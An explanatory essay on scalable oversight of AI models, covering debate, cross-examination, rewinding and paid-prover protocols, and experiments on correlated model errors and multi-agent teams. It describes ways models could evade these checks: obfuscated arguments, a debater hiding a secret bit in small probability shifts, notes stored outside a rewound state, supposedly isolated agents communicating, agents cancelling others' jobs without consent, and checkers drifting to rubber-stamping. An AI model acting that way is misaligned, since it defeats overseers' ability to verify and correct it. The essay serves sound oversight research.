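A developer that questions its own AI models knows who runs them, whereas a customer who hires two companies may not know that one owner controls both. The developer can copy a model, keep the copies in separate conversations and decide how to reward each copy's answers in training, but it may be unable to check those answers. Supervising a model on work that is too long or too difficult for its supervisors is called scalable oversight. Since 2018 some researchers have studied it as an interactive proof in which the verifier is a person or a weaker model and the provers are strong models.

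### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models by having two of them argue. The two take turns making short statements about a question, and a person then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so it is a refereed game with public messages. Like those games, it decides exactly the problems in PSPACE if a polynomial-time algorithm replaces the person and both debaters play optimally. Irving and colleagues point out that a judge who hears only one model's argument can decide only problems in NP.

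*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how a debate might go when a model writes a large change to a program. A second model claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that calls an outside library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library the program uses, and the judge looks that up without reading the program.

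The judge can decide after reading very little of the debate itself. In a protocol from *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), one debater writes out the value of every gate in the circuit that the judge would use to reach a verdict, and the other names a gate whose value is wrong. The judge reads only the name of that gate and three values, which is about 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates. The problems that a judge can settle by reading about log n bits form the class PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a polynomial amount of advice that depends only on the question's length.

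### Questions to a copy of the opponent

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, tried out debates about physics puzzles with people in all the roles. Dishonest debaters often escaped by using ambiguous words. In one example, a debater claims there are five primes up to 10, because there are three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the second count is right, but 5 is counted twice. If it excludes 5, nothing is counted twice, but the second group contains only 7. The debater can wait to see which part the opponent attacks and then choose the meaning that makes that part correct.

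Their remedy is cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate and show the judge the reply. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is under attack, so it cannot choose the convenient meaning. The debater may ask the same question about ten times and show whichever reply it likes, so it can expose an opponent whose copies contradict one another. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) also uses cross-examination, which it defines as questioning independent copies that cannot communicate. Each debater then answers like a forgetful prover in a refereed game, or like a team of isolated provers.

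Cross-examination also lets debaters argue about objects that no judge could read. Suppose they disagree about the result of a program that runs for 2^n steps and uses more memory than fits in the debate. If they search for the disputed step by repeatedly halving the run, the dishonest debater has to describe the memory at the midpoint, and any description short enough for the judge fits exponentially many states. The dishonest debater can then mean one state when the opponent attacks the first half of the run and another when the opponent attacks the second. With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask copies of the dishonest debater, as it was at the start of the debate, for single bits of the memory at any step. The most common reply for each bit gives a complete record of the run, which the honest debater can search for a wrong step.

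Barnes and colleagues write that cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, and some later accounts treat debate with cross-examination as equal to NEXP. However, *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a catalogue that lists this result, describes its proofs as lower bounds only. The proofs show that the debaters can settle every NEXP problem, but leave open whether they can settle more.

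If both debaters can be cross-examined, they can almost certainly settle problems outside NEXP. Because the debaters can swap roles, the class of problems they can settle contains coNEXP as well as NEXP, so it could equal NEXP only if NEXP = coNEXP. This agrees with the 1995 result by Feigenbaum and colleagues that two forgetful opponents can settle every problem in EXP^NP.

### Human judgement as a black box

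A classical verifier can settle PSPACE problems with a single untrusted prover, but debate needs an opponent even for these problems because the judge's opinion is not a formula. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) as saying that an interactive proof must relativise, that is, work with any black box, to be relevant to AI safety. In oversight, the black box stands for a person who can answer questions but whose reasoning nobody can write down. It can also stand for a large database or the web.

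The proof that IP = PSPACE does not work when the formula includes questions to a black box, such as a human lawyer. Its summing method evaluates the formula's polynomial at random numbers other than 0 and 1. A developer can ask a lawyer whether a contract clause is fair, but can't ask about a clause whose first bit is 17. A black box might return answers to such questions, but they would not fit together as a polynomial of low degree. In the game of quantified satisfiability, the players choose only zeros and ones, so the formula may include questions to the lawyer.

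AISI's researchers pair the classical results with versions that relativise:

| To settle every problem in | Without a black box | With any black box |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One untrusted prover | Two opponents |
| NEXP | Two isolated provers, who may collude | Two opponents who can question copies of each other |
| RE, problems whose "yes" answers some program can confirm, however long it takes | Two colluding provers who share entangled quantum particles | Two opponents who can point to places in an unlimited memory |

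In every row, the black box turns colluding or untrusted provers into opponents. The researchers leave open whether cooperating provers with a black box could reach PSPACE without going all the way to NEXP, but they think this unlikely. AISI's research agenda, *Computational Complexity Theory*, raises a related question. It describes all existing debate protocols as insufficient in some way and asks whether techniques from multi-prover proofs could improve them.

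### Can a jointly paid team use a black box?

Neither question mentions payment. The forecast protocol that Chen, McCauley and Singh designed for Oracle-3SAT pays a team of two and uses no polynomials, so it is a natural candidate. (What follows is an inference from the protocol's proof, not a published result.)

The protocol still works if the formula B contains queries to a black box, as long as the verifier can query it too. The verifier uses B only to see whether two random checks pass, and the proof that the best table earns the highest payment depends only on the share of checks that pass, not on how B is evaluated.

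The remaining step is to translate every NEXP problem that involves a black box into such checks. Each check reads only three entries of the table, while a query to the black box may be, say, 20 bits long. The table therefore needs extra entries that record, for every query, every 20-bit string y and every i up to 20, whether the first i bits of the query and y agree. Each extra entry depends on one other extra entry and one bit of the query, so a check can verify it by reading three entries. A final check queries the black box on y and compares the answer with the one in the table. This works for all queries of polynomial length, which are the longest the verifier can write out.

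A jointly paid team can thus settle every such NEXP problem with any black box. The flat-fee protocol, which pays for a classical multi-prover proof, loses its guarantee with black boxes for which MIP = NEXP fails. But the joint payment gives the team only a tiny incentive. If e is one divided by the number of checks, the team may lose only 2e²/11 for a false "no", and the extra entries make e smaller.

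A cruder payment rule makes wrong answers cost the provers more. After a "yes", the verifier draws one check, asks the first prover for all three bits and the second for one of them, and pays 1 if the check passes and the bits agree. After a "no", it pays 1 − e/6. A false "yes" earns at most 1 − e/3 on average, so either wrong answer costs at least e/6. With 1,024 checks this is about 0.00016, roughly a thousand times the loss under the forecast protocol. The loss is still exponentially small for tables of realistic size.

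No payment rule can avoid this. Suppose there are 2^n possible contract clauses and 2^n possible precedents, and the black box is a lawyer who decides whether a precedent supports a clause. The question is whether every clause has a supporting precedent. The verifier can ask the lawyer at most q questions, and its payment rule has to work whatever her opinions are.

1. Begin with a lawyer for whom each clause has exactly one supporting precedent. The team's best plan says "yes" and earns some average payment u.
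2. The verifier asks at most q questions, so under this plan there is a clause whose precedent it asks about with probability at most q/2^n. Let the lawyer change her mind about that precedent. The old plan still earns at least u − 2q/2^n, but "yes" is now wrong. The best plan now says "no", and it has to earn more than the old one by at least the loss that the rule guarantees.
3. Let the lawyer accept a precedent for the same clause that the verifier hardly ever asks about under the new plan. Now "no" is wrong, and some plan that says "yes" has to earn more again.

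Every clause again has a precedent, so the argument can be repeated with a higher payment. Payments cannot rise forever, so the guaranteed loss is at most 2q/2^n. With q = 100 questions and n = 100, this bound is about 10^−28 of the largest payment.

Two opposing provers can settle the same question with one query to the lawyer. The no-prover names a clause, the yes-prover names a precedent, and the lawyer decides. Two separately paid provers can also settle it, with payments like those for checking a colouring, and each loses a fixed amount by lying. The question is in PSPACE once the black box is allowed, so this answers part of AISI's open problem for paid provers. A team that shares its pay can solve any PSPACE problem with any black box allowed, but only if it cares about exponentially small losses.

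### Arguments with a flaw that neither side can find

Unlike a debater with unlimited computing power, a real model cannot always find the flaw in a false argument. A dishonest debater can exploit this with what Barnes called an obfuscated argument. Suppose the question is whether a huge number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. A fast test tells both debaters that it is not prime, but neither can find a factor. The dishonest debater claims that there is no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but not which one. If it guesses, the dishonest debater splits the chosen half again, and after a hundred such splits the honest debater has a negligible chance of having guessed right every time.

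In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the first debater still splits the claim into parts, but the second, called the estimator, only gives a probability that each part is true. The first debater then says whether an estimate is too high or too low and chooses a part for the next round. It wins something if the estimator's later probabilities move in the direction it predicted. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the probabilities. In the example, the estimator gives each half a probability of about 1/2. To win anything, the first debater would have to know which half contains the factor, and it does not.

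A good argument then must not depend on tiny differences in probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a way of splitting a claim ρ-stable if an error probability of at most ε in each part causes an error probability of at most ρε in the conclusion. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most of them do is stable with ρ = 4. An honest debater with unstable arguments may lose, but instability does not help a dishonest one, so it can lead the protocol to reject a true claim but not to accept a false one. An earlier version of the paper defined stability through conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was wrong. Three of the authors found and corrected the error.

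The corrected theorem covers questions whose correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a checkable proof. Let d be the number of rounds and q the number of parts in each split.

- If the first debater can answer every part and its splits are stable, it can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
- Against any first debater, some estimator holds the average payment to p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the probability that the first debater's answer is right and η is any chosen margin. The estimator's circuit needs on the order of q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η² gates, each of which may query the first debater's model.

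With suitable margins, the first debater answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε in every equilibrium of the kind studied, in which it commits to its strategy first. But the incentives shrink quickly. For ρ = 4 and ten rounds, the guaranteed payment for honesty is one part in 4^11, or about one part in four million. The margin η must be smaller than this, so 1/η² is more than 10^13. The first debater can therefore gain very little from answering truthfully, as can a jointly paid team that faces a chain of adaptive queries.

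### What a correct verdict leaves open

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, consider a debater who wins honestly while pursuing another aim. Suppose the question is whether a bridge is unsafe, and it is. The debater has many sound pieces of evidence and can choose those that hint that neglected maintenance caused the damage, although nobody asked about the cause.

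In the doubly-efficient debate protocol, one debater goes through a long random computation and reports the probability of each next bit, and the other may object to any report. An objection succeeds only if the error is above a threshold, which depends on a number d that is at least 150 and grows with the computation's sensitivity to small errors. The first debater can shift every report by up to 1/(16d) in a direction that encodes a secret bit, and its chance of winning changes by little more than one percentage point. For d = 150, the largest such shift is 1/2,400. The information that leaks is at least on the order of the square of the shift times the number of steps, so after about six million steps the judge's record may reveal a substantial part of the secret.

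Holland and colleagues propose that the opponent may also object to a steady drift over the last W steps. This catches drifts of 1/(d√W) or more, so a window of 10,000 steps catches drifts of 1/15,000 when d is 150. An unbiased debater with a true claim still wins with probability at least 3/5, and one with such a drift wins with probability at most 1/150. The judge has to do more work because it must sample every step in the window.

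A jointly paid team has the same freedom. If several perfect tables exist, the team earns the highest payment for any of them and can choose among them for reasons the verifier never learns.

### One prover and no opponent

Chen, Kalai and Xi object to debate because it requires two models of equal ability, one of which tells the truth. They ask when a verifier can manage with a single untrusted prover, even though part of the computation is a black box. They report that Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved this impossible in general. For example, if the result depends on whether the number of "yes" answers among a million human judgements is odd, one false answer changes it, so the verifier would have to check them all.

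Their main positive result is for ε-robust computations, whose output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the black box's answers are wrong. For example, if 1,000 answers split 700 to 300, the majority stays the same even if 199 of them are wrong, so it is robust for ε = 0.199. They argue that a result based on human judgement should be robust anyway, since people make mistakes, and that rephrasing a question or asking several people can often make it so.

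A robust computation gives a false output only if more than a fraction ε of the answers in some part of it are false, so a random sample will probably contain a false answer. With ε = 0.01, checking 180 random answers finds at least one false answer with probability above 5/6. The hard part is making the prover fix its list of questions and answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover first sends a checksum for each level of questions and then proves, level by level, that the lists it relies on match the checksums.

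| Setting | Queries to the black box | Verifier's time | Protection against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, d levels of questions | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | Any prover |
| Robust, prover commits through a hash | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | Polynomial-time provers |
| Black box is a low-degree polynomial | 1 | n | Polynomial-time provers |

ℓ is the number of questions in the computation, D is the depth of the circuit and n is the length of the input. The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on the permitted error. In the first row, the verifier's time still grows in proportion to ℓ. For a million questions, ε = 0.01 and a depth of 20, the term εℓD is 200,000 before including the omitted factors.

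### Rewinding instead of separate rooms

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, reduce this work by rewinding the model, which a developer can't do to a human suspect. The developer saves the model's state, asks a question, then restores the saved state before asking another. The model answers each question without any memory of the others, so each reply depends only on the saved state and the question. One rewound model therefore acts as a set of isolated provers, and Guan and colleagues show that rewinding is as powerful as classical multi-prover proofs.

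In their protocol, the model works through the robust computation and fixes an encoded record of it, including every claimed answer of the black box, but does not send the record. The verifier then rewinds the model to that moment for each symbol it wants to read. It checks that the record hangs together, picks about 1/ε of the black box's claimed answers at random and puts the same questions to the black box itself. The guarantees are as follows, for a circuit of S gates with n input and m output bits:

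- an honest model always convinces the verifier, and a dishonest one with unlimited computing power succeeds with probability at most 1/3, which repetition reduces;
- the verifier makes on the order of 1/ε queries to the black box and runs for about n + m + 1/ε steps, after reading the circuit once in advance;
- the honest model's work is proportional to the size of the computation, plus about 1/ε.

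A verifier that reads a hundred symbols and cross-checks one of them with a second prover may have only a hundredth of the original chance of catching a lie. Rewinding a model avoids this loss because the model answers each question without having seen the others.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Their black box was a small classifier that guesses a digit from six visible pixels and is right for 59.4% of such views. The computation ran the classifier on many random views of one image and took a majority vote on whether the image showed a certain digit. They varied the number of views from 2^8 to 2^26 (about 67 million). The verifier needed a median of about 76 queries to the classifier at every size, while direct evaluation needed up to 2^26. The chance of accepting a false result was below 2^−40. The verifier was faster than direct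 evaluation from about seven million views upward, and at the largest size it took 12% of the time. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation.

The number of queries is small largely because of the task. Under Guan and colleagues' rule for setting the sample size, 76 queries correspond to a vote that can tolerate errors in about 31% of the answers. A computation that can tolerate errors in only 1% would need about 2,800 queries, still far below 67 million. The test measured only the resources used, not whether a trained model would try to cheat.

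Guan and colleagues emphasise that the guarantee fails if the model can store information where the verifier does not rewind it. A model that can write a note to a file, a database or another running copy can read it after being restored and match its new answer to the old ones. The verifier therefore has to control the whole machine, as it can with trusted hardware or a virtual machine.

Rewinding would also let one model play both provers in the 2016 protocols for paid teams. The verifier could ask it for several entries of a table, restore it to its earlier state, ask for one of those entries again, and reward or fine it once for the whole exchange. This would isolate the two parts from each other, but the sizes of the rewards and fines would stay the same.

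### Copies of one model and models from different developers

The arrangements have different requirements for the models, and some models are more likely to meet them than others. The last two columns are a judgement based on the theorems' assumptions.

| Arrangement | What the verifier relies on | Copies of one model | Models from different developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | The side with the true claim argues it well | Equal ability, but the same blind spots | Fewer common errors, but perhaps unequal ability |
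| Jointly paid team | Isolation, a shared reward and a common best plan | Good fit | Needs a contract and control of every channel |
| Separately paid provers | Self-interest without side deals | Doubtful | Good fit if the developers are rivals |
| One rewound model | No memory outside the saved state | Good fit | Only if the verifier can run the model itself |

Copies of the same AI system make well-matched opponents. The winning strategy in cross-examination depends on that match, because the honest debater has to predict what copies of its opponent will say. But Barnes and colleagues suspect that the game has no equilibrium. They compare it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of one another and team-mates lose unless they make the same move. Each player has to be predictable to its team-mate but unpredictable to its opponents, which reason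 exactly as it does. Copies may also miss the same flaw or aim for the same wrong verdict, and then no debater argues for the correct answer.

Another difficulty is that models in training do not yet know which arguments the judge accepts. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) let two debaters face a series of questions and learn only from the judge's verdicts. In some cases, opposed debaters can never learn the right answers, while debaters who work together to find out what the judge accepts need only a constant number of mistakes. These cooperating debaters are not isolated and share the goal of reaching the right answer, so the result gives no reason to trust a team with other goals. Lechner and colleagues also construct problems that cooperating debaters can learn with d mistakes from a perfect judge, but that take on the order of d·k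 mistakes if the judge rules wrongly k times.

Copies of one model suit a jointly paid team better than models from different developers. The developer can give all the copies the same reward and run them in separate conversations. Copies that reason in the same way can also settle on the same best plan without discussing it. With models from different developers, the verifier needs a contract that fixes each developer's share of the payment, and it must ensure that the companies do not secretly connect their models. With either kind of team, an incentive of 10^−28 has no practical effect in training.

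Separate payment fails if the provers care about their total pay, as the colouring game showed. If two copies of a model each count the other's reward as their own, they might send and approve a false colouring without agreeing to do so beforehand. Rival companies have less reason to cooperate in this way.

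## What experiments and incidents show about AI teams and AI opponents

The theorems about paid provers assume that the provers can find the right answer, that isolated provers cannot exchange messages, and that each team or prover follows the strategy that pays it the most. Language models may violate all three assumptions, and the verifier may be another model that makes mistakes. Most experiments that test these assumptions were run for other purposes.

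### A second prover for a weak judge

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, trained neural networks to act as verifiers and provers. They compared a prover that sends a single message, a prover that answers several rounds of questions, two provers that argue for opposite answers, and two isolated provers on the same side. The two on the same side share one reward, which rises the more often the verifier accepts, whether or not the claim is true. The single prover under questioning has the same incentive, while the verifier is rewarded for being right. These are the incentives of a classical multi-prover proof, whereas an MRIP team can also earn money by answering that the claim is false.

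In one experiment, small networks had to decide whether two graphs of about ten points were the same apart from their labels. The verifier's network was too shallow to distinguish the two graphs in many pairs. With one prover and several rounds of questions, it learned to recognise matching graphs almost perfectly, while the other arrangements brought no improvement. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this result to the task. The verifier can pick a point in one graph and ask for the matching point in the other, which is easy to learn with one prover and harder with two.

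Their other experiment used 4,877 Python programming problems, each with a correct solution and a copy containing a subtle bug. The median bug changed only seven characters. GPT-4o acted as the provers and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and both went through eight rounds of training. The verifier did best when it either questioned one prover or had two provers on the same side. Both setups raised its accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. The second prover helped on the hardest cases: when the verifier judged each solution ten times, fewer solutions were misjudged all ten times with two provers than in any other setup.

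Opposed provers did worse because the verifier learned to reject almost everything. Hammond and Adam-Day suspect that it is easier to argue that one line contains a bug than that every line is sound. They then changed the training so that the verifier sometimes learned from the true label instead of its own guess. This improved results on the hardest cases for every arrangement, especially debate. It also made the verifier much more accurate on its own, while average accuracy with provers changed little, so the provers' earlier advantage probably came partly from a poorly trained baseline.

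The results are evidence about both the team and the opponents, but only weak evidence about joint payment. They also come from models that are now two years old.

Debate has been tested with language models for longer. In 2024 Khan and colleagues tested it on questions where the debaters had information that the judge lacked, and Kenton and colleagues extended the tests to other tasks and to judges that were simply weaker than the debaters. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) summarises these studies and an earlier one with human judges. Judges were more accurate after hearing two opposed models than after questioning a single adviser who had to defend a wrong answer half the time. However, Hammond and Adam-Day report that Kenton and colleagues found debate helped little compared with letting the judge answer alone. Kenton and colleagues thought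 this might be because they had not trained their debaters. Later in 2024, Arnesen and colleagues found that training made the judge more accurate with debate but not with a single adviser, and that the debaters learned to quote more evidence.

These results support the opponent model in one respect, which is that an opponent protects the judge from an adviser arguing for the wrong side. They do not show that the judge reaches the truth whenever one side has it, as the theorems require. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with a single prover and a model as verifier on two sets of very hard questions. Answers the verifier accepted without asking for a revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

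### When two models agree

Agreement among provers is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the provers tend to make the same mistakes, as language models often do. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another 12,000. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first collection and 42% in the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did accurate models from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, in a study of 130 models. Models acting as judges gave higher marks to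 models that make mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy.

The newest measurements, in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), are of much stronger models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses in 400 cases with known answers. They were right 92% of the time on average, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means they always fail together.

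These two numbers are enough to calculate what agreement is worth. If each model errs with probability p and the correlation is ρ, both err with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 0.08, the probability that both models are wrong is 0.0064 if they are independent and 0.0064 + 0.56 × 0.0736, or about 0.048, if they are correlated. Because there are only two possible responses, the models agree whenever both are wrong.

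| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 84.6% | 88.8% |
| Both wrong | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| They disagree | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 0.75% | 5.1% |

By this formula, the correlated models make the same mistake 7.4 times as often as independent ones would. Hossain and colleagues measured a ratio of 7.7. A verifier that trusts one model is wrong 8% of the time. If it accepts only answers on which two models agree, about 5% of the answers it accepts are wrong, compared with about 0.8% if the models were independent.

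The calculation also implies that when one of these models is wrong, the other gives the right answer only 40% of the time, compared with 92% if their errors were independent. A weaker but less similar model may expose more errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open models, which were right about 66% of the time. By the same kind of calculation, a small model would contradict a leading one on about 55% of its mistakes. But it would also contradict many right answers, so the two would disagree in about 35% of cases instead of 6.5%, and the verifier would have to settle these disputes.

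In larger groups, everyone can also be wrong. Josef Chen, in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict, so no method of choosing among their answers could be right more than 94.8% of the time. With so few joint failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

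A majority vote may be wrong even when at least one model answers correctly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. At least one was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that were wrong on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

When AI models argue as opponents, a single model that knows the answer can help the verifier, since it needs only to win the argument. This advantage disappears if the opponents share a blind spot. When the models are a jointly paid team, the verifier can infer from their agreement only that they follow the same plan. If both provers overlook the same proof, the flat-fee protocol pays them for a wrong "no".

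### Paying models for agreement

Despite these shared errors, researchers have used agreement between models as a reward in training. In the simplest method, from *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a model generates several solutions to a problem and trains on those whose answers match the consensus of other models. On one set of mathematics problems, this raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for training on true answers and 1.5 for training on the model's own most frequent answer. On two other sets, accuracy fell by 1.3 and 0.7 points. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, improved on all three sets. By contrast, *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (2025) mentions preliminary experiments in which rewarding agents for consensus often made their conclusions less correct.

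Plain agreement is easy to obtain by giving the answer that everyone expects. Peer prediction, a method from economics, pays for something more specific. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), one model gives an answer, and an "expert" model uses it to predict the answer of another. The first model's score is

log P(other's answer, given this answer) − log P(other's answer).

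Suppose the expert initially gives a 0.25 probability that the other model will say "B", then raises it to 0.5 after seeing the first answer. If the other model says "B", the score is log 2, or about 0.69. If the expert had given "B" a probability of 0.9 before seeing the first answer, the score couldn't exceed 0.11, so an answer that only repeats the obvious scores low. The expert scores highest on average by stating its true probabilities, as a forecaster does under Brier's formula.

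Qiu and colleagues state a theorem that if all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers relate, honest answers form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher reward on average. In their experiments, they retrained an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive, using 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. The retraining restored most of the lost truthfulness, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters. A judge of that size, asked directly which answers were good, gave a less useful training signal. Qiu and colleagues report that such judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

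The theorem is weaker than the definition of an MRIP protocol, which requires every best plan to give the right answer. If all the models swapped "yes" and "no" and the expert knew it, their answers would predict one another just as well and earn the same scores. (This follows from the formula, and Qiu and colleagues do not discuss the case.) Such a swap is less likely in practice because an expert that has learned ordinary language would expect the words to have their usual meaning. Shared errors are a more serious problem. Honesty here means reporting what the model believes, and models with a common misconception can predict one another very well. Since each model has its own score, the method is closer to paying provers separately than to paying them as a team.

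Rewards can also teach a checker to stop checking. In *PROVE* (2026), an agent accepts or rejects a peer's work. Accepting earns 1 if the work is correct and costs 1 + λ if it is not, where λ is an extra penalty for harm. Rejecting earns 1 if the work is wrong and costs 1 if it is correct. If the peer is right with probability p, an agent with no evidence earns on average

p − (1 − p)(1 + λ) by accepting and (1 − p) − p by rejecting.

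In this environment the peer is right 86% to 87% of the time. Without an extra penalty, blind acceptance earns about 0.73 and rejection loses the same amount. Rejection is better only when the penalty λ is above about 11, and this threshold rises as the peer improves. Agents that learned from feedback on earlier rounds drifted towards accepting everything. After ten rounds, they justified 55% of the relevant verdicts by citing earlier rounds.

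The same thing can happen to a separately paid checker such as Alice in the colouring game. To prevent it in training, the verifier might plant known mistakes so that the checker is rewarded for careful checking often enough to learn it.

### Isolation

Any protocol that relies on questioning provers separately fails if they can secretly talk to each other. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), the evaluator METR reported that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with one another.

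The flat-fee protocol shows how much isolation matters to a jointly paid team. Suppose the true answer is "no", and provers who can communicate always succeed in passing off a false proof. If they find a channel with probability q, a false "yes" earns them up to

q + (1 − q)/3,

compared with 1/2 for an honest "no". Lying therefore pays once q exceeds 1/4. If the verifier repeats the proof until false ones almost never succeed without a channel, the limit rises to 1/2. It can tolerate a still higher risk by paying more for "no", but with a fee of 0.9, a team that can prove a true "yes" gains only 0.1 by doing so.

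Removing the agents' messaging tool may not isolate them. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) simulated clinics in which each patient's agent tried to book an urgent appointment. Only some groups of agents could message one another, but all could write to shared patient notes. For four of the five models, groups without messaging did at least as well as groups with it. In another simulation, agents acting for researchers shared a computing budget but had no shared notes, and groups without messaging did far worse than groups with it. Shared notes can thus carry information between provers in the way Guan and colleagues warn about.

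Opponents depend less on isolation, except when the verifier relies on private messages or cross-examines copies of a debater.

### Agents with a common goal

Isolating capable provers is still not enough if the team doesn't choose its best plan. The team model assumes that provers with the same interests act as one. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a team were copies of the same Claude model and had the same overall task.

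In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even a program that treated only the 27 needed to reach 95% would cost $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice, and Srinivasan and colleagues took the single agent's choice as the standard. They ran each combination of model and arrangement about 30 times.

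With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's detection rate for sepsis was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, a program had to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how a single agent behaves, or from how the team behaves on another task.

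Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. They had another model read the records and note whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across models, but only 4 points higher among runs that were alike in these three behaviours. On the news task, the behaviours explained part of the gap consistently for only one model. Because the analysis is statistical, something else could have caused both the missing checks and the lower scores.

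The table gives the average gain over the ordinary team on the sepsis task.

| Change to the team | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A group chat | 12.5 |
| A safety document written by the manager | 15.2 |
| One programmer with responsibility for overall safety and power to change any file | 26.4 |
| The document and the responsible programmer together | 31.8 |

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Combining the document with a responsible programmer was the most reliable remedy on both programming tasks, although with Opus 4.6 an 8-point gap remained on the news task. Similar measures also helped in a third domain, writing consulting proposals.

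The agents in the study gained nothing by shirking, unlike the workers in Holmstrom's theory, but they still left the most important check undone. A jointly paid team could make the same mistake if each prover attended only to its own messages. In many MRIP protocols the first prover has to know the whole plan to send the answer bit, so it is the natural one to hold responsible. The study did not test this, since it had no payments and no question with a correct answer.

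### Agents with separate goals

The agents in Paliskara and colleagues' study each served a different user and had no common goal, which makes them more like separately paid provers. The study compares groups of these agents with a single coordinator that serves all the users, across 77 scenarios in four environments and with up to five models. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, groups of Claude Opus 5 agents that could talk to each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

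Many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of 4 to 10% in groups of 16. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with such interference usually had a higher total score, so that score alone may not show how a group's members were treated.

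In another environment, agents arranged a shared meal or trip, and one user had a special request. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in 94% to 99% of cases, but had it in context when ordering in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed episodes. With no change, Opus 5 groups kept the request in 45.5% of the reruns. When the system refused to place an order until the agent had read its messages, they kept it in 73.1%. Putting one agent in charge of ordering made almost no difference here, although a leader had helped with the computing budget.

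These failures matter when agents are paid separately, because agents that never act, or that act before reading, do not give the best replies that Chen and colleagues' equilibrium requires. The study provides little evidence about opponents, since its users competed for resources but not in a zero-sum game.

None of these experiments pays language models by an MRIP rule. Researchers could adapt Hammond and Adam-Day's programming task to test joint payment. Two provers would jointly receive 1/2 for calling a program correct. If they called it faulty, they would have to supply an input on which it fails. They would receive 1 if the verifier confirmed the failure and nothing otherwise. Both would then gain by exposing a bug that either had found.

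If half the programs were faulty and each prover missed a fifth of the bugs, the verifier would be right 90% of the time with one prover and 98% with two whose misses were independent. If the two provers' misses were as strongly correlated as the errors Hossain and colleagues measured, it would be right about 93.5% of the time. Such an experiment would show whether trained models respond to a shared reward for the truth, but not whether isolation helps, because the verifier can check a failing input without questioning the provers separately.
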